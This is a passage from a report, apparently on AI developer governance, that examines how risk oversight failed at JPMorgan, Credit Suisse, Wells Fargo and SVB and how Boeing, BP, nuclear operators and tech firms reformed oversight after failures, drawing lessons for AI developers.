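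The fund's managers have much weaker incentives than its owners. A manager who charges 0.05% of assets a year would earn about $500 a year from an extra $1m in the fund, which wouldn't pay for one day of an AI expert's time. The voting record of Vanguard, a fund company, is consistent with this. In 2024 it supported none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies, mostly because it considered them too prescriptive or unrelated to material financial risks.

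Investors' behaviour at Anthropic's listing also suggests that they mainly wanted growth. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that investors sought nearly seven times the number of shares available, despite the warnings about existential risk. This doesn't prove that buyers were indifferent to safety, since some may have believed that Anthropic was the most careful developer, and others may have thought a catastrophe too unlikely to affect the price. Prices may also be a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so an investor choosing between them has no reason to take that danger into account.

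At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make this easier to believe, because public investors can't remove him for missing a profit target, but they would also protect him from investors who thought he was moving too fast. An index fund could vote against the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect, but the founders could elect them anyway.

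## Why did the three lines fail at large banks?

Banks have employed risk officers and internal auditors for longer than most companies, and government supervisors inspect the work of both. Yet several large banks have lost billions on risks their own staff had already measured. Investigators later read the emails, minutes and limit reports, so the record of what each line did as the danger grew is unusually clear.

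### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2bn on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Bruno Iksil, a trader in London, held such large positions that rivals called him the London Whale. He worked for the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced how the losses happened in a 2013 report.

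The portfolio was supposed to protect the bank if many companies defaulted. In late 2011 management wanted the traders to make it less risky. Selling would have been expensive, so they bought positions meant to offset the old ones, and the portfolio's nominal size tripled from $51bn to $157bn in three months. When prices moved against them, the traders began to value their positions more favourably. According to the subcommittee, this hid $432m of losses by mid-March.

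The second line could see that something was wrong. Between January and the end of April, the office broke its risk limits more than 330 times, or almost three times a day. The portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the price of credit risk exceeded its limit by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Managers usually responded by questioning the measure or raising the limit. When another measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3bn in a year, a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it turned out to be almost exactly right.

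The most notorious change involved value at risk, in this case an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in 20. In January the office's positions pushed the whole bank over its $125m limit. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the CRO, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase to $140m while the office finished a new model. When the new model came into use at the end of the month, the office's value at risk fell from $132m to $66m, although the traders had not cut their positions.

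The office had some reason to replace the old model, which its staff thought was too cautious, and started work on a new one in 2011. But one of the office's own employees built the replacement, and JPMorgan's reviewers approved it before he had made all the improvements they wanted. Staff had to copy figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look about half as volatile as they were. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67m to $129m.

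The people who should have challenged the traders were poorly placed to do so. Irvin Goldman became the office's CRO only in January 2012, with little risk management experience, and he answered partly to Ina Drew, the executive who ran the office. A separate group checked the traders' valuations, but the SEC found it "unequipped to cope" with the portfolio's growing size and complexity.

On 30 March, internal audit rated the office's controls as needing improvement, but the portfolio had already reached its full size. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later judged the internal audit processes for these trades inadequate. The OCC had been concerned about the auditors beforehand but was slow to act. *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities*, a report by the US Treasury's inspector general, concludes that a stronger and quicker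 response might have limited the losses.

A review by JPMorgan's directors found that nobody had told the board's risk committee about the portfolio's problems before newspapers wrote about the London Whale in April. A week after those articles, Dimon told analysts that the affair was a "tempest in a teapot".

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When it defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5bn. The bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and concludes that the bank's systems had identified the risk but staff had failed to act on it.

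Archegos mostly used swaps, in which the bank pays the client any gains on a set of shares and the client pays the bank any losses. The client first puts down a deposit, called margin, in case it can't pay. Until 2019, Archegos's swap margins averaged 20% of the value of the shares. Archegos then asked for a lower rate, pointing out that another bank charged less, and Credit Suisse agreed to 7.5%. At the time this seemed fairly safe, because Archegos's swaps bet on falling prices while its other holdings at the bank would gain from rising ones. By the following spring, Archegos was betting heavily on rising prices in both, but the bank kept the low rate.

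The margin also stayed fixed in dollars for the life of a swap. Suppose Archegos deposits $7.5m against $100m of shares, and the shares double in value. The bank pays Archegos the gain but still holds only $7.5m, which is now 3.75% of the position. A 10% fall in price would cost $20m, so if Archegos could not pay, the bank would lose $12.5m. Credit Suisse had a contractual right to demand more margin when Archegos held too much of any one company's shares. Archegos regularly did, but the bank never used the right.

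The unit that served hedge funds had its own risk team, which set margins and belonged to the first line. When the team's head died in February 2020, managers replaced him with a salesman who had looked after Archegos for years. As experienced staff left, the bank hired less experienced people and gave each of them more clients.

The credit risk department, in the second line, set one limit on the most the bank was likely to lose if Archegos defaulted and another on losses in a market crash.

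| When | What risk staff saw | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Likely maximum loss more than ten times the $20m limit | Kept the margin terms |
| July 2020 | Crash loss of $828m against a limit of $250m | Discussed a new system of margins, but never introduced it |
| August 2020 | Likely maximum loss more than 25 times the limit | Switched to a milder crash scenario, under which the loss was still nearly twice the limit |
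| Early 2021 | Breaches still growing | Raised the limits to $50m and $500m; asked for $750m more margin and got $500m |
| March 2021 | Positions of $20bn, four times those of the next-largest swap client | Set a target of April for better margin terms |

Some staff did object. In 2020 the credit analyst who covered Archegos complained that the first-line team was "run by a salesperson learning the role". His supervisor agreed and raised the matter, but the team told them it was making progress. More senior risk managers gave the two little support and even repeated the first line's argument that a sudden margin increase might drive Archegos away.

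In February 2021 software engineers calculated that Archegos would owe another $3bn in margin if the bank applied the rules that already covered Archegos's other holdings. Paul, Weiss found no evidence that the salesman shared this number with the second line. He ordered a gentler proposal, which would have required about $1.3bn, and Archegos ignored it. On 8 March an oversight committee of senior executives decided to ask for $250m if talks with Archegos made no progress. Over the next two weeks the bank paid out $2.4bn of excess margin at Archegos's request, and both the first and second lines approved the payments.

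Credit Suisse's fear of losing Archegos as a client was hard to justify by then. If Archegos had paid the $3bn, the bank would have had that much more to set against its losses. If Archegos had taken its positions to another bank, Credit Suisse would have lost some fees but avoided most of the danger.

Internal audit had examined the causes of a similar failure months earlier. In March 2020 another client, the hedge fund Malachite, had defaulted and cost Credit Suisse $214m, about 31 times the bank's total earnings from it. The bank set up the oversight committee partly in response. Malachite's margins had also been fixed, and the same credit analyst had covered both clients. But Malachite dealt with a different department, which checked its own clients for similar risks and found none.

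The board received regular updates on the repairs after Malachite but did not hear about Archegos, because nobody on the oversight committee passed on what they had learned. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of 24 March, two days before the bank declared it in default.

Credit Suisse removed nine executives and recovered about $70m in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. Credit Suisse (2021) accepted all the findings and promised to make Archegos a turning point for its risk management. Less than two years later, after further scandals and heavy customer withdrawals, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over the bank.

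### Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank

At Wells Fargo, branch staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts that customers had not asked for. Some employees had noticed the problem by 2002. A 2017 report for the bank's independent directors described how the risk officer for the branch business answered mainly to the head of that business, while the central risk department had little authority over the officer. Internal auditors generally found the controls effective and did not ask why so many employees were cheating. In 2015 managers told directors that the bank had dismissed 230 people over false sales. When the bank settled with the authorities in September 2016, the directors learned that the true number was about 5,300.

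Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42bn in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement", a board that failed to hold executives accountable, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. In 2022, when the bank's model showed that it was over its limit for interest rate risk, managers brought the result back within the limit by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. Supervisors warned the bank that year about weak risk management and internal audit.

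The bank also had no chief risk officer (CRO) for about eight months in 2022. This may have slowed its response, but it can't explain the original mistake, because the bank bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a CRO. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* announces a second inquiry because the first was quick and limited in scope, so the official account of the failure may still change.

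### Limits, models, rank and deadlines

At JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, a breached limit started a negotiation. Managers could ask for more time, dispute the measure or raise the limit while trading continued. Each extension could look reasonable by itself. For example, Archegos had always paid when Credit Suisse asked for margin, even in the turbulent markets of early 2020. But after months of breaches, staff at both banks had learned that a breach rarely had consequences. Paul, Weiss recommended that Credit Suisse "treat limits as limits".

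Changing how a risk was measured had the same effect as raising its limit, and directors were less likely to notice. JPMorgan, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank all switched to a more lenient model or scenario while they were over a limit. All three had technical arguments for the change, and outdated models need replacing. But the timing is suspicious because people tend to look for errors in results they dislike and accept results they like. JPMorgan's staff called an alarming loss estimate garbage but did not find the spreadsheet error that halved another estimate. A bank could guard against this by running the old and new models side by side for several months and asking someone outside the business to explain the difference.

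Rank and revenue also affected who won arguments. At Credit Suisse, the credit analyst understood the danger better than most of his superiors, but he had to persuade a salesman who was afraid of offending the client. At Wells Fargo, the risk officer depended on the executive whose sales methods she was supposed to question. Better information would have helped little, since both already knew enough to object.

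When findings have no deadlines, people can agree that a problem exists and do nothing about it. In September 2020 Credit Suisse's oversight committee discussed Archegos and asked the credit risk department to "revisit the counterparty at a future meeting", without saying when. The next discussion came almost six months later. This time the committee named a person responsible and set an April deadline, but that was too late, and the fallback demand of $250m was far too small. The bank's risk committees also worked from data that were four to six weeks old, while Archegos's positions were growing quickly.

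### Badly applied, or badly designed?

According to Credit Suisse's report on its $5.5bn Archegos loss, the bank's control structure was adequate. The limits worked and the analysts raised concerns, but people with the power to act chose not to. On this reading, the bank needed better managers, more experienced risk staff and firmer deadlines. Other banks' results support this view. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo also dealt with Archegos but lost little or nothing, partly because they held enough margin or sold the shares sooner. Large banks generally use some version of the three lines, so the model alone can't explain Credit Suisse's loss.

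The report may slightly understate the structure's part in the failure. It was commissioned by directors who had overseen the controls, and it suited them to have the people below them blamed. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, an article in Risk.net, reports that shareholders weren't satisfied and voted against releasing top executives and directors from liability. But British and American regulators also sharply criticized how the bank had run the business, so the failings the lawyers described were real.

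The opposite reading is that several lines give everybody a reason to leave a risk to somebody else. Credit Suisse's traders said credit risk was not their responsibility and left it to the first-line risk team. The business that team belonged to had two heads, and neither thought he was in charge of the American swaps. The bank recorded the trades in London, where executives relied on a service agreement with their American colleagues to meet their duties under Britain's rules for senior managers, according to the same article. Each line could point to the other's role, because the first owned the risk and the second had approved the payments.

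Credit Suisse's experience also suggests that applying the model with more care is not enough. After its loss on Malachite, the bank carried out an audit, created a committee of senior executives and discussed Archegos there twice, but within a year it lost more than 25 times as much on Archegos. The committee could order remedies, but it left the talks with Archegos to the business unit that wanted to keep Archegos as a client.

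These cases don't show how often the model fails, because prevented failures leave no public report. Suppose the risk staff at many banks face 100 dangerous positions and deal with 95 early. Investigators write reports about the other five, and every report describes staff who ignored breached limits. They would write the same five reports if the banks had faced only five dangerous positions and missed them all. To tell these situations apart, researchers would need the banks' own records of breached limits, including the many that led a trader to cut a position before anything went wrong. Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, whereas the staff saw it among hundreds of others.

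The first reading better explains why some banks did well, and the second explains why the failures look so alike. The three lines do little to stop such failures when the second line can only persuade, though they don't make them inevitable. A bank can keep the model and fix this by attaching an automatic consequence to each limit, such as a ban on new trades with a client until its exposure falls. After Archegos, Credit Suisse imposed strict time limits for fixing breaches.

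### What would carry over to an AI developer

An AI developer could easily repeat JPMorgan's change of risk model. In the earlier release example, a model solved 57% of hacking tasks with one attempt at each, and 66% with better tools and several attempts. A developer that had always allowed better tools and several attempts could switch to the one-attempt test and bring the model back under its 60% threshold without making it any safer. The developer might have a good technical argument for the switch, as JPMorgan did, but it should still report both results to the board for a while.

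Commercial pressure would also carry over. Credit Suisse feared that Archegos would move to another bank, and a developer may fear that its customers will move to a competitor with a newer model. A safety researcher who wants a stricter filter can then lose the argument just as the credit analyst did. Open findings without deadlines may be even more dangerous for a developer, because it can release another model before anyone returns to the problem.

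Other parts of these stories are specific to banking. Silicon Valley Bank failed in two days because depositors could demand their money at once, and an AI developer has no depositors. Credit Suisse could have protected itself by collecting margin, but a developer can't ask users for a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe. A bank can also sell most of its positions, though sometimes at a terrible price. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back weights it has published.

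Banks also had much clearer warnings than AI developers do. The shares Archegos bet on had a market price every day, so the bank could measure its risk in dollars and see that it was 25 times the limit. A developer has no comparable daily figure for the chance that its model will help someone cause a disaster. Its failures might therefore come less from ignored warnings than from dangers nobody measured, which stricter enforcement of limits would do little to prevent.

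The three lines failed at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse even though the banks were trying to protect their own money, which gave everyone from the traders to the directors a reason to want the controls to work. At Wells Fargo, the misconduct directly harmed customers and went on for more than a decade. Some managers played down the harm because most of the false accounts had cost customers nothing in fees. A developer whose model mainly endangered outsiders would have the same weak incentive to look closely.

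## What changed in aviation, oil, nuclear power and technology companies after failures?

Bank failures mostly cause financial losses, but when an aircraft maker, oil company or nuclear operator loses control of a risk, people who had no part in the decision can die. That is closer to the danger from frontier AI. Companies in all three industries reorganised their internal oversight after disasters, and some technology platforms did so after scandals. One of these reforms has lasted more than four decades and another lasted nine days. How long a reform lasts is not enough to show that it works, since an oversight office can remain in place without preventing the next accident.

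### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

In both 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, software meant to prevent a stall repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

From 2019, Boeing made changes that gave it a much stronger second line on paper. Its board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that year. According to Boeing (2019), after a five-month review the board recommended a new product safety organisation and decided to consider safety experience when choosing directors. Boeing had all its engineers report ultimately to the chief engineer, and opened a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up. In January 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. Boeing's *CASO Report 2022* (2022) describes this office as separate from day-to-day business and says its head reports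 regularly to the board's committee.

More than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect aircraft and approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They must act independently of Boeing while doing this work, although Boeing pays them. In 2021 Boeing moved the management of this group away from its design engineers and business units.

Congress had ordered an expert review of such arrangements. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Employees doubted that Speak Up reports were really anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems, but managers did not consistently enter these reports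 into the company's safety system. Managers who decided pay and promotions might also have to investigate complaints from their own reporting chain.

Some Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf had new supervisors on paper but still reported to the old ones. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these engineers, though managers could still punish them through pay or furlough rankings. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the changes were working, Boeing had none. Product safety also made up only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

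The panel had nearly finished its work when the door plug blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024. According to *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, workers had opened the plug for a repair without creating the required record. As a result, nobody inspected the plug after they closed it, and the missing bolts went unnoticed. Boeing's board had a safety committee that met often, which later helped the directors in court, but its meetings could not reveal work that the factory had not recorded.

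The FAA then became much stricter. It grounded 171 aircraft for inspection and limited 737 production to 38 a month until October 2025, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). It also found hundreds of quality violations. In one case, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve an aircraft so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the colleague had already concluded it did not meet the standards.

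The FAA fined Boeing $3.1m for these violations, the most the law allowed, and Boeing paid (Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*). Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that Boeing could absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. He has a point, since the fine is less than the price of one aircraft. The production limit could hurt Boeing far more. If Boeing could have built 47 aircraft a month and sold them for $50m each, a limit of 38 would have delayed $450m of revenue every month, about 145 times the fine. The actual effect was smaller because Boeing often struggled to build even 38.

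The FAA also tested Boeing before letting it issue final safety certificates again. The agency had withdrawn that authority for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and it returned the authority to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). This is stronger evidence than most reforms get, although Boeing's staff knew about the comparison and had reason to be careful.

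Evidence from inside the factories comes mainly from Boeing. Each team used to decide whether an unfinished aircraft should move down the production line. Boeing now applies the same criteria everywhere, and its vice president of quality said the change had helped halve out-of-sequence work, according to Head Topics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*. Boeing also reports that Speak Up submissions were more than 500% higher in the first two months of 2024 than a year earlier. It counts this as progress, but staff may have submitted more reports simply because the accident alarmed them.

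In September 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company was pushing to build 737s at a rate of 47 a month but was "not stable yet", according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9* (2026). By November Boeing had postponed that target to early 2027, which suggests that it no longer raises output regardless of problems. Its safety chief, Don Ruhmann, warned the same month against relying only on dashboards and reports, because difficult information usually appears first on the factory floor. He spoke a day after Boeing announced it would cut 5% of its commercial workforce, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). People who fear for their jobs may be slower to bring him that information.

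### BP between two disasters

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found failings at every level of the company and called for a director with expertise in process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks, as distinct from protecting individual workers from falls and similar injuries.

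BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, after the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urgently recommended an independent review (*Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, studied BP's five American refineries. It concluded that BP's leaders had not provided effective process safety leadership (EHS Today, *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership*, 2007). These leaders had seen injury rates improve and wrongly assumed that the risk of explosions was falling too. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it took a fall in offensive chatbot answers as evidence that its agents would not break into other companies' systems.

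One of the panel's ten recommendations was for an independent monitor to report to BP's board for five years, according to CBS News. BP gave the job to a member of the panel. But in 2009 the US workplace safety agency fined BP $87m for failing to fix problems identified after the explosion, according to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup*.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a well for BP, killed 11 workers and started the worst offshore oil spill in US history. After each earlier accident, BP had repaired the part of the company that had just failed. The Baker panel had looked only at refineries, and the well belonged to BP's exploration business. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced official criticism of BP's safety management back to accidents at a Scottish refinery in 2000.

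BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, still gave great weight to injury rates. On the day of the explosion, managers from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept someone off work. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them about the well. Everyone on board had the right to stop unsafe work, but nobody used it in time. That right does little for people who don't recognise the danger, and it is daunting to use on a rig that costs about $1m a day.

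BP's next chief executive, Bob Dudley, created a Safety and Operational Risk division. It placed its own experts in refineries and exploration projects, with authority to intervene in any of BP's technical activities, according to EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* (2010). A spokesman quoted by Claims Journal (2010) said the division's head would be stronger than BP's earlier safety chiefs because his representatives could step in. The division also audited compliance with BP's common standards, so one executive, who reported to Dudley, oversaw both second-line and third-line work.

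According to a leaked memo discussed in *Safety Versus the Bottom Line*, by the campaign group Oil Change International, Dudley judged every business's performance solely on safety for the last three months of 2010. In November 2010 BP also appointed Frank Bowman to its board, more than three years after the Chemical Safety Board asked BP to add a process safety expert to it. Bowman, a retired admiral, had served on the Baker panel while running the nuclear industry's trade association, according to his 2007 testimony to Congress, *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*.

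BP reported that its most serious process safety incidents fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. The new division probably contributed to the decline, but BP was also selling operations, including the Texas City refinery, so it had fewer places where an accident could happen. In 2022 a fire at a refinery BP operated in Ohio killed two workers.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The staff there recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

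A presidential panel recommended that the nuclear industry set up a body to police itself, and utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* (2011) reported that INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. Some of the inspectors work at other plants, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*. They can spot flaws that the plant's own staff have stopped noticing, and they take good ideas back to their own plants.

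INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but has shown them to the chief executives of all the utilities at their annual meeting. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how an executive whose plant had a bad rating had to sit among peers who knew the rating and could press for improvement.

Nuclear utilities had good reason to press one another on safety. They own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner money even without an accident. Under federal law, if a serious accident exhausts a plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all other reactors must contribute more than $100m per reactor to the compensation. An accident could also turn the public against every plant. The oil spill commission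 concluded that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO could use its influence. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO took its complaints about the company's top managers to the board of directors, and the two most senior executives soon left. INPO could not close a plant itself, but the directors found its criticism much harder to ignore once the regulator had shut this one.

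INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission that self-regulation had transformed the nuclear industry's safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Emergency shutdowns and serious incidents became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. But the regulator tightened its rules in the same years and the operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Peer inspectors also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid, leaking for years, had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. Neither INPO nor the federal inspectors had caught the leak.

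### Could AI developers do the same?

AI developers have copied only parts of this system. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, several have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, but the forum doesn't inspect or rate its members. Mehta's proposed clearinghouse would collect similar reports for the government. Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI liability, borrowed a different part of the nuclear system in 2024 when he proposed making developers liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were careless, and requiring them to carry insurance. He expects the insurers, who would have to pay for the damage, to study the risks and press developers for better safeguards.

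A full equivalent would send, for example, Google's security staff into Anthropic for two weeks to examine who can open the model weights. The main obstacle is competition. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so an inspector from Ohio could not take customers from a plant in Pennsylvania. An inspector from a rival AI developer might learn training methods worth billions. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting peer inspections to subjects such as physical security and incident response, and by having permanent staff lead them, as INPO does. Antitrust law is another obstacle. The oil spill commission thought oil companies might need an exemption before they could inspect each other.

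Developers would also need a financial reason to care about each other's safety, since a rival's accident might otherwise bring them new customers. Suppose there are six developers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the law makes the other five pay $5bn each towards the damage. Each developer would then lose an average of 5 × 0.001 × $5bn, or $25m a year, because of its competitors' accidents. Inspections that halved that risk would save each developer an average of $12.5m a year.

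### Facebook's privacy order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not rely on companies to police each other. In 2019 it accused Facebook of violating an earlier order on privacy, partly in connection with the Cambridge Analytica affair. Besides the $5bn payment, Facebook accepted an order that rebuilt its internal oversight for 20 years:

- An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and an independent nominating committee chooses its members.
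- Compliance officers run the privacy programme, and only the committee can remove them.
- Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must separately certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order. A false certificate could expose them to personal penalties.
- An outside assessor examines the programme every two years and must gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on management's statements. The FTC can remove the assessor.

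These terms address several weaknesses of the ordinary three lines model. The chief executive can't dismiss the compliance officers, and management can't replace a critical assessor with a more lenient one. But two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, arguing that it left alone the business model that had led Facebook to collect so much data and did not hold Zuckerberg accountable for what had already happened.

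In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order too. It relied partly on the outside assessor, who had found serious gaps in the privacy programme. Meta denied the accusations and challenged the proceedings in court. The assessor had apparently done its job, since the regulator learned about the gaps, but after three years the new offices had not closed them.

The quality of risk review can also change while the offices responsible for it stay the same. In 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of product changes. Meta replied that people would still review new and complex issues. Automation might well make routine checks more consistent, but an employee who reviews hundreds of small changes may be the first to notice a pattern in them.

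### Teams and councils that companies could close

Facebook had a civic integrity team, which tried to limit the spread of false and inflammatory posts around elections. The company introduced emergency measures before the US election of November 2020, then dissolved the team in December and divided its members among other groups. A mob attacked the US Capitol five weeks later. Frances Haugen, who had worked on the team, later leaked thousands of internal documents and said the company had acted as if the danger were over.

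Facebook answered that it had moved the work into a larger organisation so that more of the company would benefit. That argument has some merit, because safety staff who sit with a product team know the product better. But the staff lost a common leader who could argue their case to the heads of those products. Much the same happened to OpenAI's safety researchers when the Superalignment team broke up.

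In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an AI ethics council and planned four meetings for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google cancelled the council after nine days, before it had met. The council had no power to block products, so Google gave up little by closing it.

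Microsoft has kept its internal bodies longer. Its Aether committee, which dates from 2017, consists of researchers, engineers and lawyers who advise senior executives on difficult uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, one of its founders, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. He gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how often the company followed that advice. Microsoft later added an Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses. The newsletter Platformer reported that in 2023 Microsoft kept this office but laid off a separate ethics team that helped product designers apply the company's principles. The office probably survived because it had become part of product approval, while the designers could work without the ethics team.

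### Why did some reforms last?

| Reform | Outside pressure | Power to stop work | Do competitors share the loss? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, from 2019 | Strong in law, but the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing | Staff acting for the FAA could refuse approval | Hardly | The offices survived, but did not prevent the 2024 accident |
| BP, from 2007 | Fines and an independent monitor | Workers could stop unsafe jobs | Partly | Refinery reforms did not protect the drilling business |
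| BP, from 2010 | Regulators, courts and public anger | Safety staff could intervene | Partly | Fewer serious incidents, in a smaller company |
| INPO | A strict regulator and an insurer | None of its own | Yes | Still operating |
| Facebook's privacy order | The FTC, for 20 years | Limited | No | Still in force, with compliance in dispute |
| Facebook's civic integrity team | Public criticism | None | No | Dissolved |
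| Google's council | Almost none | None | No | Cancelled after nine days |
| Microsoft's committee and office | Little before recent AI laws | Some, through reviews | No | Still operating, though one ethics team has gone |

Outside pressure best explains which bodies survived in these eight well-known cases, though they can't settle the question. Facebook was free to dissolve its civic integrity team, but it must keep its privacy committee for as long as the order requiring it applies. Microsoft is an exception, which suggests that a body can also last by becoming useful to the company's ordinary work.

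Outside pressure is less reliable at making a reform effective. Boeing had a regulator, a new board committee and a new safety officer, and still let an aircraft leave the factory without four bolts. The NTSB found that the FAA had failed to ensure Boeing corrected repeated problems with the removal of parts. The pressure worked much better when the FAA limited production, because executives could not treat that as a small expense.

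Deepwater Horizon showed that authority to stop work isn't enough by itself. That authority did matter at Boeing, where the employee acting for the FAA refused to call a defective aircraft compliant. But he worked for a company that wanted to deliver the aircraft, and his colleague knew whom to pressure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has lasted without any such authority, but only because a regulator could shut the plants INPO criticised.

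The best explanation for why nuclear operators were willing to police each other seems to be that an accident at one would hurt them all. Oil companies were also hurt by a competitor's accident when the US government suspended deepwater drilling for several months after BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster. According to Insurance Journal, the oil spill commission's staff wanted an independent safety body that could carry out audits. The companies founded a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but they placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for them, and it was much weaker than INPO. A law that made AI developers pay for each other's accidents might also produce a weak institution unless an insurer or a regulator acted on the inspectors' ratings.

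## Does enterprise risk management improve outcomes?

Researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of companies at a time to try to learn whether those with strong risk offices generally do better, since case histories of failures can't show this. The best-known studies cover insurers and banks.

### Insurers and their market value

*The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011) compared the Tobin's Q of US insurers that used ERM with that of insurers that did not. Tobin's Q is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. It was about 20% higher for the insurers that used ERM.

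A 20% difference in Q is very large. Suppose an insurer has $10bn of assets, $8bn of debts and shares worth $2.5bn. Its Q is the combined value of its debts and shares divided by its assets, or 1.05. For its Q to be 20% higher, at 1.26, with the same assets and debts, its shares would have to be worth $4.6bn, or 84% more. A risk programme could hardly add that much value alone, so part of the gap probably reflects the kind of company that adopts ERM.

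To see how this could happen, suppose ERM has no effect at all, but well-run insurers are worth more and also adopt it more often:

| | Value per $100 of assets | Insurers with ERM | Insurers without ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | $120 | 40 | 10 |
| Poorly run | $100 | 10 | 40 |
| Average value per $100 of assets | | $116 | $104 |

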